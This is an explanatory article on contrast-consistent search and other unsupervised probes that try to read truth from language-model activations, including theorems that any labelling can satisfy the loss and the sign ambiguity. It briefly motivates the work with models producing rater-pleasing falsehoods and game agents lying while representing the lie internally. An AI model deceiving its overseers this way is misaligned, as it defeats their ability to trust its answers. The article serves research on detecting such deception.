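# Many self-consistent answer sets: how unsupervised probes of language models settle on one

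## How a probe learns to answer yes-or-no questions without labels

A language model is a program that predicts which words are likely to come next in a text. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, layer by layer. The list it computes at one layer for one piece of text is called an activation. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a judgement about the text, such as whether a statement is true. Researchers usually train probes on statements that people have labelled. Training an unsupervised probe uses no labels, only the requirement that its answers be consistent with each other, so that a question does not get both a yes and a no.

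Many sets of answers are self-consistent, which is a problem for methods that rely on true answers being self-consistent and most others not. The exact reverse of the truth is self-consistent, and answers that track a speaker's opinion or an accident of wording may be too. A labelling assigns yes or no to every question in a dataset, and the target concept is whatever the user wants the probe to read, usually truth. Which labelling a probe learns, and whether it matches the target concept, depends on the training objective, the data, the prompt and the random starting point.

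### The case for leaving labels out

Asking a language model a question may not produce a true answer, because the usual training objectives are not the same as truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) gives examples. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, because people write them down. A chatbot trained for engagement may produce text that is compelling but false. Where human raters score the answers, a false answer that they cannot catch scores as well as a true one. Burns and colleagues attribute the problem to the objective rather than the model's ability, so they do not expect larger models alone to fix it. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) still gives imitated mistakes and falsehoods that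 please raters as the reasons for this line of work. It adds that the problem may get worse as people apply models in domains where human feedback is less reliable.

A supervised probe does not rely on the model's output, but it does rely on people for its labels. This matters little unless people cannot answer the questions, in which case the labels are missing or wrong. Training without labels also avoids the assumption that whatever truth-values a model represents agree with those of human annotators, a subtler advantage that Schouten and Bloem (2025) mention in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*.

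This approach assumes that the model's activations hold better information than its output. Burns and colleagues argue that they may, because information about truth helps with many of the predictions a model has to make. They give the example of agents trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players profit from lying to one another. Such agents might learn to lie in ways that are hard to detect while still representing internally whether they are lying.

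### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS). It starts from a list of yes-or-no questions and a trained model, whose weights stay fixed.

The first step is to write each question twice, once with each answer. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) uses the example "Are cats mammals?", which becomes one text ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No". The two texts form a contrast pair, in which exactly one is true and nobody needs to know which. Any two mutually exclusive answers will work, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review.

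Next, the user runs both texts through the model and records an activation for each, a⁺ for the "Yes" text and a⁻ for the "No" text. Burns and colleagues usually used the activation at the last token (the last word or piece of a word) in the last layer, though the middle layers worked better for two of their models.

These raw activations have a problem. The members of a pair differ in two conspicuous ways: one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. Only the second difference is of any use. Yet a probe that merely read the last word could give every "Yes" text a probability near one and every "No" text a probability near zero. Those outputs are confident and sum to one, and they amount to answering yes to every question in the dataset. To block this, Burns and colleagues normalise the two groups separately. They compute the mean activation of all the "Yes"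 texts, μ⁺, and the mean of all the "No" texts, μ⁻, and subtract each from its own group:

z⁺ = a⁺ − μ⁺  and  z⁻ = a⁻ − μ⁻

A simplified picture shows why this helps. Suppose that ending in "Yes" adds a fixed vector u to the activation, that being true adds a vector v, and that being false subtracts v. If the right answer is yes for half of the questions, then half of the "Yes" texts are true and half are false. The contributions of v cancel in the mean, so μ⁺ contains u but not v, and subtracting it takes out the word while leaving the truth value in place. A single mean for both groups would not do, because the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts would still form two separate clusters. (Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, which they consider less essential.)

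The cancellation depends on a balance between questions whose right answer is yes and those whose right answer is no. If the right answer were always yes, μ⁺ would also contain v, and in this picture the subtraction would remove the information about truth along with the information about the word. Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in their datasets, but a user without labels can't do that. Canavan and colleagues give the example of searching for malicious code, where most of the available examples are likely to be benign.

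The probe itself is about as simple as a classifier can be:

p(z) = σ(θ · z + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here θ holds one weight for each number in the activation, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, which can serve as the probability that the text is true. Training the probe means choosing θ, a direction in the space of activations, and the output depends only on how far along that direction an activation lies.

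An ordinary probe would choose it by comparing p with the labels. CCS replaces the comparison with two penalties on the pair of outputs, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = (min{p⁺, p⁻})²

The consistency loss is zero when the probabilities assigned to a statement and its negation sum to one, as they should. On its own, this loss can be minimized uselessly by outputting one half for everything. The confidence loss rules out that solution because it is small only when at least one of the two outputs is close to zero. Burns and colleagues also interpret the confidence loss as a version of the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. The CCS objective is the sum of the two losses, averaged over all the pairs.

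| Outputs (p⁺, p⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2) | (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0, 0) | (0 − 1)² = 1 | 0² = 0 | 1 |

The pair (0.9, 0.2) is slightly inconsistent, since its outputs sum to 1.1, but it is fairly confident and its total loss is low. The pair (0.5, 0.5) is perfectly consistent but has five times the loss. As the last row shows, the confidence loss is also not enough on its own, because a probe that called every text false would bring it to zero. Neither loss uses the correct answer to the question.

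The confidence loss is low when either output is near zero but takes no account of outputs near one, which biases the probe downwards. A probe forced to give the same output to every text would minimise its total loss at 0.4, with a loss of 0.20, rather than at the neutral value of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by squaring the minimum of four numbers, p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. With their version, the pair (0.9, 0.2) has a confidence loss of 0.01, because 0.9 is 0.1 away from 1. Schouten and Bloem also use this symmetric form.

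Training starts from random weights and uses gradient descent to adjust θ and b in small steps that lower the loss. Burns and colleagues trained the probe ten times from different starting points, with 1,000 passes over the data each time, and kept the run with the lowest loss.

The trained probe still gives two estimates of one quantity, since p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ both stand for the probability that the answer is yes. The last step is to average them:

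answer = ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

For (0.9, 0.2) this gives ½ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, which is above one half and counts as a yes. But the loss does not determine which side of one half means yes, so Burns and colleagues reported whichever choice gave the higher accuracy on the test set.

### Two simpler methods on the same pairs

A probe can also use the contrast pairs without a consistency or confidence loss. The two texts in a pair are almost identical, so subtracting one normalised activation from the other, d = z⁺ − z⁻, cancels most of what they share (the topic, length and style of the question) and leaves what distinguishes them. If they differ mainly in truth, d should point one way when the answer is yes and the opposite way when it is no.

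One method looks for this split with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a cloud of points varies most. It projects every difference onto the top principal component of the differences and splits the questions at zero. Burns and colleagues introduced it alongside CCS, reasoning that a direction which separates two clusters well should have high variance. But they knew that variance depends partly on scale, and that one could stretch or shrink a direction inside a network without changing the network's behaviour, by adjusting the later layers to compensate. They therefore also tried searching for directions along which the differences fall into two tight clumps, whatever the scale.

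The other method is k-means clustering with two clusters, which Farquhar and colleagues use alongside the first. The algorithm places two centres among the differences, assigns each difference to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the mean of its members, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Like CCS, both methods split the questions into two groups without determining which group is the yes group.

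### The experiments of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models, all now old: T5, UnifiedQA, T0, GPT-J, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The questions came from ten existing datasets covering review sentiment, text topics, whether one sentence follows from another, short-story endings, reading comprehension and physical common sense. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), used 60% for training and the rest for testing, and phrased each task in 8 to 13 ways.

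They compared CCS with two ways of asking the model directly. Zero-shot prompting takes the answer the model gives the higher probability. The calibrated version moves the threshold until the predictions split evenly, which corrects for a general bias towards one answer. They used logistic regression, a supervised probe on the same normalised activations, as a ceiling. They left T0 out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

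| Method | Needs labels for training | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | no | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | no | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| CCS | no | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Logistic regression (ceiling) | yes | 83.7% | 2.4 |

CCS was more accurate than the model's own output, a striking result for a method that uses neither labels nor that output. It was also less sensitive to phrasing. The average gain of four points was uneven across models. T5 alone accounts for more than half of it, with accuracy rising from 58.8% to 71.5%. On RoBERTa, CCS did about two points worse than calibrated prompting. The top principal component, with no consistency loss, reached 70.1%.

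CCS scored 12.5 points below the ceiling set by logistic regression. Logistic regression is also a linear classifier and used the same activations, so a linear method could have closed most of that gap. CCS often found a worse direction than training with labels would have.

In recent comparisons, CCS scored below supervised probes by a margin that varied widely between models. These comparisons report the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured 0.85 for CCS and 0.92 for a supervised probe on Mistral-7B, but 0.54 and 0.80 on the much smaller GPT-2. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well probes spot errors in answers that the model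 itself had generated. On question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, CCS scored 0.56 and a supervised probe scored 0.81. The performance of CCS also depends on the dataset. With Llama-2-7B, Schouten and Bloem found that CCS was at least 99% accurate on simple statements about cities, translations and comparisons, but 54% accurate on a dataset about whether one text implies another.

### The claim behind the method

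Accuracy on a benchmark does not explain why CCS should find truth in particular. Burns and colleagues suggested it would because a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, and they thought few other features in a language model were likely to behave this way. If so, a direction with a low loss would probably be a truth direction, and the method would have a justification that does not depend on checking its answers.

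Burns and colleagues backed the claim with several tests. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset, so it had not just learned a peculiarity of the reviews. In another test, they put a series of absurd answers before each question, including one that places the 1992 Olympics on the moon. With UnifiedQA, the accuracy of calibrated prompting fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The other models were mostly unaffected, and Burns and colleagues found that putting correct answers before the question had a similar effect, so the drop may come more from the unusual prompt than from imitating falsehoods. In a third test, they used a version of DeBERTa whose output carried little information about the answer. CCS still reached 93.7% on the Amazon reviews,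 compared with 71.6% for a method that used the output.

These results are strong evidence against the view that CCS only recovers the model's output or the quirks of one dataset. They don't test the premise that few features other than truth would satisfy the consistency properties. Farquhar and colleagues disproved that premise a year later by showing that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the consistency properties perfectly.

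## Why every labelling can satisfy the consistency loss

The disproof by Farquhar and colleagues consists of two theorems about the CCS loss, and the proofs need only school algebra.

### Zero loss for any labelling

Take any labelling of the questions and call it h, so that h(q) is 1 where the labelling has a yes and 0 where it has a no. It may be correct, absurd or the outcome of coin tosses. Now define a probe that outputs h(q) for the "Yes" text of each pair and 1 − h(q) for the "No" text. According to the first theorem, this probe has the lowest possible loss and its answers are exactly h. To prove it, put the two outputs into the formulas:

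consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = (min{h, 1 − h})² = 0, because h is either 0 or 1

answer = ½ [h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

Both penalties are squares, so no probe can have a loss below zero. The proof assumes only that h takes the values 0 and 1.

The right answers to "Are cats mammals?", "Is Paris in Italy?" and "Is seven a prime number?" are yes, no and yes, but there are 2³ = 8 ways to label the three questions. Labelling a question yes gives its pair the outputs (1, 0), and labelling it no gives (0, 1). The loss is zero in both cases, so all eight labellings have a total loss of zero.

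| Cats | Paris | Seven | A rule that produces these answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Always yes |
| yes | yes | no | The question is not about numbers |
| yes | no | yes | The right answer is yes |
| yes | no | no | The question begins with "Are" |
| no | yes | yes | The question begins with "Is" |
| no | yes | no | The right answer is no, or the question names a city |
| no | no | yes | The question is about numbers |
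| no | no | no | Always no |

Two quite different rules both produce the labelling in the sixth row, so these three questions are not enough to tell them apart. Each additional question doubles the number of possible labellings. A dataset of 1,000 questions has about 10³⁰¹, and only one of them labels every question correctly.

### Changing the answers without changing the loss

A sigmoid function never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a real CCS probe can approach the outputs in the first theorem but cannot reach them. The second theorem therefore starts from any probe p and any labelling g. For each question where the probe's answer agrees with g, the construction keeps both outputs. Where the answer disagrees, it replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. The altered probe has exactly the same loss as the original, and its answers match g.

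The consistency loss for a pair is the square of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1. When the pair's outputs are replaced, this sum becomes (1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1, which is the same number with its sign reversed, so the square does not change. The replacement only reorders the four numbers in the symmetric confidence loss, p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, so that loss does not change either. The answer, ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)], becomes ½ [(1 − p⁺) + p⁻], which is one minus its old value, so yes and no answers swap.

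For instance, the pair (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8), and both have a symmetric loss of 0.02. Under the original loss of Burns and colleagues, they would have losses of 0.05 and 0.02, so the theorem needs the symmetric loss. The proof also has a small gap, because an answer of exactly one half stays at one half after the replacement, and CCS counts it as a no both times. But this happens only when p⁺ and p⁻ are equal, which is very unlikely in a trained probe. Reversing every answer in the dataset is the special case in which every pair is replaced.

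In a companion post, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues concluded that if CCS finds truth, the consistency loss itself cannot explain why. The explanation must be inductive biases, the tendencies of a training procedure to arrive at some solutions rather than others. Whether those biases favour truth is an empirical question.

### What a linear probe can express

The probes in both theorems are in effect lookup tables that can give any output for any question, whereas a CCS probe is linear. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't show that a linear probe can express an arbitrary labelling, or that training would find it. In the post they add that the burden of proof should fall on those who expect linear probes to discover knowledge and little else, since nobody has given a theoretical reason to expect this. The theorems remove an argument for CCS, but they don't by themselves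 predict that it will fail.

One can get an idea of how much the restriction to linear probes excludes by counting equations. Write t = θ · z + b for the number that goes into the sigmoid. The two outputs of a pair sum to one exactly when t⁻ = −t⁺. Suppose that the probe should also be equally confident about every question, so that t is always +m or −m for some fixed margin m. With s = +1 for a yes and s = −1 for a no, each pair then sets two equations:

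θ · z⁺ + b = s m  and  θ · z⁻ + b = −s m

N pairs give 2N linear equations in d + 1 unknowns, which are the d weights in θ and the constant b. If d + 1 is at least 2N, and no equation's left-hand side is a linear combination of the others, a solution exists for every choice of signs. With activations of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe could therefore fit every labelling of 2,048 questions. Multiplying θ and b by ten then multiplies the margin m by ten, which pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1 and the loss towards zero.

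That count applies to raw activations. CCS first subtracts the group means, so the z⁺ vectors sum to zero over the whole dataset, and so do the z⁻ vectors. Summing the left-hand equation over all N pairs therefore removes the θ terms and leaves N b = m S, where S is the number of yes answers minus the number of no answers. The right-hand equation likewise gives N b = −m S. Both can hold only if b = 0 and S = 0, so an exact solution with equal margins must answer yes to exactly half of the questions.

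Three questions cannot split evenly, so none of the eight labellings in the table has such a solution. Larger datasets still have many labellings that meet the condition. With 600 questions, about 3% of the labellings are balanced, which is roughly 10¹⁷⁹ labellings, and 4,096 dimensions are enough to fit any one of them.

The condition also depends on equal margins. If the margins can differ, exact consistency requires only that the t⁺ values sum to zero. With enough dimensions, a probe could give the three questions t⁺ values of 6, −3 and −3. These correspond to probabilities of 0.998, 0.047 and 0.047, and to the labelling yes, no, no. Doubling all three values lowers the loss further. The only labellings the probe cannot produce are "always yes" and "always no", because numbers that are all positive, or all negative, cannot sum to zero.

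Subtracting the means also lowers accuracy on unbalanced datasets. The 2023 post *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* works through a toy dataset in which the right answer is yes for a third of the questions. Even a probe that has found the true direction scores only 66.7% on it, because the subtraction pushes one pair to the wrong side. The effect was milder on two real datasets from the original CCS experiments, where accuracy fell considerably once the split reached about 20/80 for film reviews and about 10/90 for a dataset about whether one text implies another.

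When there are many more questions than dimensions, a linear probe can no longer fit random labels exactly, because the equations outnumber the unknowns. A labelling then needs some support in the activations. Truth may have that support, but it is not obvious that other properties do. For example, both texts of a pair share the same topic, so a direction that registers only whether the question is about numbers gives both the same output and incurs a high consistency loss.

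To satisfy the consistency loss, a direction has to encode whether a property of the question matches the answer word. Let a be +1 if the question has the property and −1 if it does not, and let c be +1 for the "Yes" text and −1 for the "No" text. Suppose that half of the questions have the property and that the activation contains the term a c w, where w is a vector at right angles to everything else in the activation. Along w, the "Yes" text then scores a and the "No" text scores −a, up to a constant factor, which is an exact solution with equal margins. Truth has the same form, because a text is true when the right answer matches the word at its end, so the loss does not distinguish truth from any other match that the activations contain in this way.

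How many such matches a model represents is an empirical question. A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post gave a reason to expect many. If a model has separate directions for a, c and their match, later layers can compute any yes-or-no function of a and c in a single linear step, so the model may store the match by default. Subtracting the group means removes the direction for c and leaves the other two.

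### Adding more rules of logic

CCS uses only one rule of logic, the negation rule, so an obvious remedy is to add more. In 2023, Hänni and colleagues proposed searching a model for features that obey all the rules of inference in a logical system. One such rule is that if A and "A implies B" are both true, then B is true. A stronger version requires the probabilities to be coherent, meaning that some probability distribution over complete descriptions of the world reproduces the probability of every sentence. They had not yet tested the proposal.

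The extra rules would remove many labellings. For example, all 16 labellings of the four statements A, B, "A and B" and "A or B" pass under the negation rule alone. If the labels must also follow the meanings of "and" and "or", the answers for A and B determine the other two, so only four labellings pass. In general, a dataset built from k logically independent statements and any number of their combinations has 2ᵏ coherent labellings. A random labelling of a dataset with many combinations would almost certainly break a rule.

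But the truth values of A and B themselves remain free, because logic constrains how the truth values of statements relate, not which basic statements are true. Someone who believes the earth is flat, and accepts everything that follows from that, has beliefs that pass all these tests. Farquhar and colleagues expect that further consistency properties would rule out trivial distractors, such as a random word at the end of the prompt. They don't expect them to rule out the beliefs of other people or characters, which a capable model can simulate and which have the same logical structure as its own.

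Hänni ran into a similar difficulty with preferences. Ranking gambles by the expected value of any quantity satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice. If we looked for a model's preferences by searching for a feature that ranks gambles in line with those axioms, a feature that ranked them by expected rainfall would meet this criterion as well as one that tracked what the model was aiming for.

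Coherence may also be too strict a test for the feature one wants. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a model's own beliefs are coherent probabilities, because calculating such probabilities is intractable even approximately. A strict test could therefore reject the model's knowledge along with the distractors, and loosening it would let more distractors through. Ordinary language also adds noise. Hänni points out that "suppose A; then B", "A and B" and "A implies B" are hard to tell apart in natural text, and it isn't clear which reading a language model would adopt.

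### How many coherent viewpoints are there?

Burns had considered this objection in 2022 and thought it manageable. Farquhar and colleagues summarise the reply as saying that some truth-like features besides the model's knowledge will exist, but few enough that one can list them and pick out the right one. A model that predicts human text benefits from representing what people in general would say, but benefits less from representing what one particular celebrity would say on every question, unless the prompt asks for it. One could find a direction with a low loss, then search for another that is uncorrelated with it, and continue until no more turn up. If that left the model's own view and the typical human view, one could tell them apart using questions that no person can answer, on which the human view should be uncertain and the model's view may be confident.

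Farquhar and colleagues disagree about how many viewpoints a model might represent, and think there could be many. Representing what different political groups, cultures, superstitious people and famous individuals believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and language models can represent a very large number of features. In the post, Farquhar and colleagues add that the simulated agents need not be human or ignorant. An advanced system might model another advanced system with different aims, or a near copy of itself that is wrong only about the question at hand, since imagining that one is wrong is a useful way to reason. Difficult questions would not distinguish these agents from the model's own view, because both would give confident answers. Some viewpoints might also appear only under particular prompts, so a list made with one prompt could be incomplete.

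Linear probes can also be combined to produce more consistent answer sets. Suppose that three probes are exactly consistent with equal margins, and that they track the beliefs of three people. Adding their weights gives a fourth probe that is also exactly consistent. It answers each question with the majority view of the three, and the resulting set of answers may match nobody's beliefs. Since three equal votes never tie, scaling up the weights can make the probe arbitrarily confident. Additional logical constraints do help here, because majority views are often incoherent. If one person accepts both A and B, another accepts only A and the third accepts only B, the majority accepts A and B separately but rejects "A and B".

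Neither side has measured how many coherent viewpoints a model represents. Farquhar and colleagues say they lack solid empirical evidence, and report a failed attempt to get some. They built a dataset of propositions that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, hoping CCS would learn the beliefs of people who hold that stance. The resulting probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy. The model, Chinchilla, dated from early 2022 and may have been too weak, and they could not rule out a bug. Most of them still gave their hypothesis a 90–95% probability of being right, and one gave it 75%.

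I find their second point stronger than their first, or at least more important in practice. Even a short list of candidates is of little use without a way to tell which one is the model's own knowledge, and a few labelled questions won't identify it if the candidates agree on everything that people can check. Farquhar and colleagues name some results that would change their minds: evidence that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from knowledge it simulates, a loss whose logic singles out the model's own knowledge, or an objective test of whether a method has recovered it.

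### The same problem in concept extraction

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it. The two theorems in effect prove that the CCS loss does not identify truth. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with a 2019 result by Locatello and colleagues on disentangled representations, which describe data by separate factors, such as an object's shape, colour and position in a picture. The 2019 result indicates that one cannot identify such factors without supervision, because different sets of factors fit the same data equally well.

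Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat the problem in general. They assume that hidden concepts generate a model's activations through an unknown process, and ask when it is possible to identify the concepts from the activations. In a small example where this fails, an activation takes the value u half of the time and v the other half. In one explanation, two equally common concepts, c and d, always produce u and v respectively. In another, concept a is present three quarters of the time and produces u in two cases out of three and v in the third, while concept b is present the rest of the time and always produces v. Both explanations predict the same activations, but when the activation is v, the concept is certainly d under the first explanation and equally likely to be a or b under the second.

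Their main theorem relates identifiability to two sets of transformations of the concepts. Those in the first set are consistent with the assumptions about how the concepts are distributed, and those in the second are consistent with the assumptions about how concepts produce activations. The concepts are identifiable if the only transformations in both sets are harmless, such as listing the concepts in another order.

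Even if concepts combine linearly, assuming that they are statistically independent is not enough to identify them. If they follow normal distributions with equal variance, rotating them gives another set of independent concepts that fits the data equally well. If at most one concept has a normal distribution, the set is unique apart from trivial changes. Squires and Ravikumar derive a similar guarantee for sparse concepts, of which at most s are active at a time. Each concept adds its own vector to the activation, and if any 2s of those vectors are linearly independent, the data determine the concepts up to order and scale. The scale may be negative, so the data still do not determine which end of a concept's axis means yes. The sparse autoencoders commonly used to extract concepts from language models do not impose this condition on the vectors, and can recover very different concepts from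 the same data when only the random seed changes.

Squires and Ravikumar do not discuss CCS, but their framework suggests what a repair would require. Negation consistency allows one to change the answer to any question without changing the answers to the others. Linear probes, normalised activations and further rules of logic each exclude some of those changes. An additional assumption about how models store truth might exclude the rest, but it would have to be one that simulated beliefs do not also satisfy. Even then, this would guarantee only that the method recovers a definite set of concepts, and somebody would still have to work out which of them is truth.

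## Why the probe cannot tell "true" from "false"

The CCS loss does not determine which end of a direction in activation space means "true". If a probe with weights θ and constant b answers every question correctly, then the probe with weights −θ and constant −b answers every question wrongly and has the same loss. This sign symmetry is a special case of the second theorem of Farquhar and colleagues. It is the hardest case to avoid, because a linear probe can always reverse all of its answers, whereas reversing an arbitrary subset may take more dimensions than the activations have.

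### Reversing every answer at once

The sigmoid function satisfies σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). Changing the sign of θ and b therefore turns every output p into 1 − p:

σ(−θ · z − b) = 1 − σ(θ · z + b)

In the second theorem, this replacement applied only to selected questions. Changing the signs applies it to all of them, and therefore reverses every yes-or-no answer without changing the symmetric loss, for any model, layer or dataset.

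Gradient descent does not favour a probe over its mirror image. Under the symmetric loss, the gradient at (−θ, −b) is the negative of the gradient at (θ, b), so two runs that start from opposite weights remain opposites at every step. Farquhar and colleagues drew their starting weights from a distribution centred on zero and set b to zero, which makes opposite starting points equally likely. Training is therefore as likely to produce a probe that gets 90% of the answers right as its mirror image, which gets 10% right.

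The constant b does not help either. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* that the averaged answer is above one half exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻, which happens when θ · (z⁺ − z⁻) is positive. This condition does not include b, so changing b can change the probabilities but not the answers.

The simpler methods have the same problem. Principal component analysis cannot distinguish a direction w from its opposite, −w, because the variance along both is the same. Even using labels to find the direction does not always determine its sign. EleutherAI, a research group, extended the principal component method with a term that uses labels to favour directions that separate the average true statement from the average false one. This term measures the separation as a variance, which is also the same for w and −w, so EleutherAI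 needed labelled examples a second time to choose the sign.

### Why the lopsided loss does not help

The original confidence loss of Burns and colleagues lacks this exact symmetry because of its downward bias. For a probe that gives every text the same output k, the total loss is

k² + (2k − 1)² = 5k² − 4k + 1

which is lowest at k = 0.4. A loss that prefers low probabilities might seem to distinguish "false" from "true" after all. But the preference applies to texts rather than to answers. The constant probe gives 0.4 to both the "Yes" text and the "No" text, and its answer is ½ [0.4 + (1 − 0.4)] = 0.5 for every question.

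Where the outputs vary, swapping the two outputs of each pair is another reversal that leaves the original loss unchanged. The pair (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.2, 0.9), and its loss is still 0.05, because neither penalty depends on which output belongs to which text. The answer moves from 0.85 to 0.15. If the two normalised activations of every pair were exact opposites, a linear probe could make this swap by changing the sign of θ and keeping b. Real activations are not exact opposites, so one orientation may have a slightly lower loss. That difference depends on how the midpoints of the pairs are spread along θ, and there is no reason to expect the lower loss to go with the truth rather than its reverse.

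With the symmetric loss, a constant probe has a loss of 0.20 whether it outputs 0.4 or 0.6. The correction removes an unmotivated preference for low probabilities, but it also makes the tie between a probe and its reverse exact.

### Choosing the sign with labels

The usual fix is to check the probe's answers against the correct ones and reverse all of the probe's answers if fewer than half are right. A probe with accuracy a then scores a or 1 − a, whichever is higher. Burns and colleagues evaluated CCS this way for simplicity, and the practice is common. *How Well Do Truth Probes Generalise?*, which compares several probing methods, also uses labels to set the sign of the unsupervised probes.

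Deciding which of the probe's two outputs means "true" takes one bit of supervision, the answer to a single yes-or-no question about the whole dataset. Labeling 1,000 questions would take 1,000 bits. But if a coin toss decided the orientation instead, a probe that is 71% accurate when oriented correctly would have an expected accuracy of 50%.

Choosing the better orientation also inflates weak results, since no probe can score below 50%. A probe that answers 100 balanced questions by flipping a coin gets 50 right on average, but individual runs miss that number by about four on average. Choosing the better orientation turns a run with 46 right answers into one with 54, so the average reported accuracy is 54.0%. The excess over 50% is exactly half the probability of a perfect 50–50 split, so it shrinks as the number of questions grows.

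| Questions | Average reported accuracy of coin flips |
|---|---|
| 20 | 58.8% |
| 100 | 54.0% |
| 400 | 52.0% |
| 1,000 | 51.3% |

The inflation is much larger for untrained linear probes, and adding questions does not remove it, because a random direction's errors on different questions are not independent. If truth accounts for much of the variation between the two texts of a pair, a random direction will usually align partly with truth or with its opposite, so it will tend to be right or wrong on many questions at once. Half of such probes might score 65% and the other half 35%. Choosing each probe's sign to give the higher score would then raise their average accuracy from 50% to 65%.

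Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, measured this baseline and recommended comparing CCS with untrained probes rather than with random guessing. Fry and colleagues did so on five datasets. Random probes averaged 63.9% and CCS averaged 71.1%, so training added about 7 points, rather than the 21 suggested by a 50% baseline. With GPT-Neo, one of their models, random probes scored 56.0% and CCS scored 55.1%. Against the 50% baseline alone, that CCS score might have looked like a weak but real success.

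The choice of sign can also hide a failure to generalise. Burns and colleagues chose the better sign for each test set. If they also did this when they tested a probe on datasets it was not trained on, their results show that the direction still separates true answers from false ones, but not that the same end of it still means "true".

### Choosing the sign without labels for the target questions

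Logic offers one way to distinguish true from false without labels. Swapping true and false throughout keeps a statement and its negation consistent, but it can break the rule for "and". Suppose A is true and B is false, so "A and B" is false. A reversed probe classifies A as false, B as true and "A and B" as true, which is impossible because a conjunction cannot be true when one of its parts is false.

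| A | B | "A and B" | Reversed answers (in the same order) | Are they coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false, false, false | yes |
| true | false | false | false, true, true | no |
| false | true | false | true, false, true | no |
| false | false | false | true, true, true | yes |

Burns and colleagues suggested a version of this test in 2022. It uses two statements that the probe puts in different groups, which should therefore have opposite truth values. Their conjunction, "A and B", must then be false, so the group the probe puts it in is the false group. Their disjunction, "A or B", must be true, so its group is the true group. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used conjunctions in this way to make CCS fully unsupervised.

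The method assumes that the model represents the truth of simple and compound sentences along the same direction and with the same sign. It also assumes that the model handles "and" correctly. If the activations represented "and" as "or", the reversed answers would be coherent and the test would wrongly select them.

The evidence on the first assumption is mixed. *CCS on compound sentences* describes probes trained on simple answers from TruthfulQA with two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The probes were about 75% accurate on conjunctions, close to their 76% on simple answers, but only 61% to 64% accurate on disjunctions. Untrained probes scored between 55% and 58% on the compound sentences, which suggests that the sign was chosen separately for each test set using its labels. If so, even the good result for conjunctions does not show that the sign carries over, which the method requires.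 The post attributes the poor result for disjunctions to the ambiguity of "or", which may or may not allow both parts to be true. That ambiguity should matter less in the test that Burns and colleagues proposed, where exactly one of the two parts is supposed to be true.

Normalisation also causes a problem if every conjunction joins two statements with opposite truth values, because the conjunctions are then all false. Subtracting their own group means would remove the information about truth, as it does in any dataset where the right answer is always the same. To avoid this, the user could reuse the means from the simple questions, or mix in an equal number of disjunctions, which should all be true.

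A simpler solution is to use a few easy questions with known answers. The user applies the probe to them and keeps the orientation that gets most of them right. If the probe is 71% accurate on such questions, the user will pick the better orientation about 93% of the time with 11 questions and about 98% with 21. If the probe is only 55% accurate, the user will pick the better orientation about two times in three with 21 questions. These figures assume that the probe's errors are independent. The method also assumes that "true" lies at the same end for easy and hard questions, which nobody can check directly if the hard ones have no known answers. The two kinds of question may differ a great deal. For instance, EleutherAI trained probes in contexts where a model answered truthfully, then tested them on harder questions in contexts where it had learned to make systematic errors.

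The user could also choose the orientation that agrees more often with the model's own output. If the errors of the probe and the output are independent, the output only has to be correct more than half of the time for this comparison to favour the right orientation. UnifiedQA's output was still 70.9% accurate when Burns and colleagues put absurd answers before each question.

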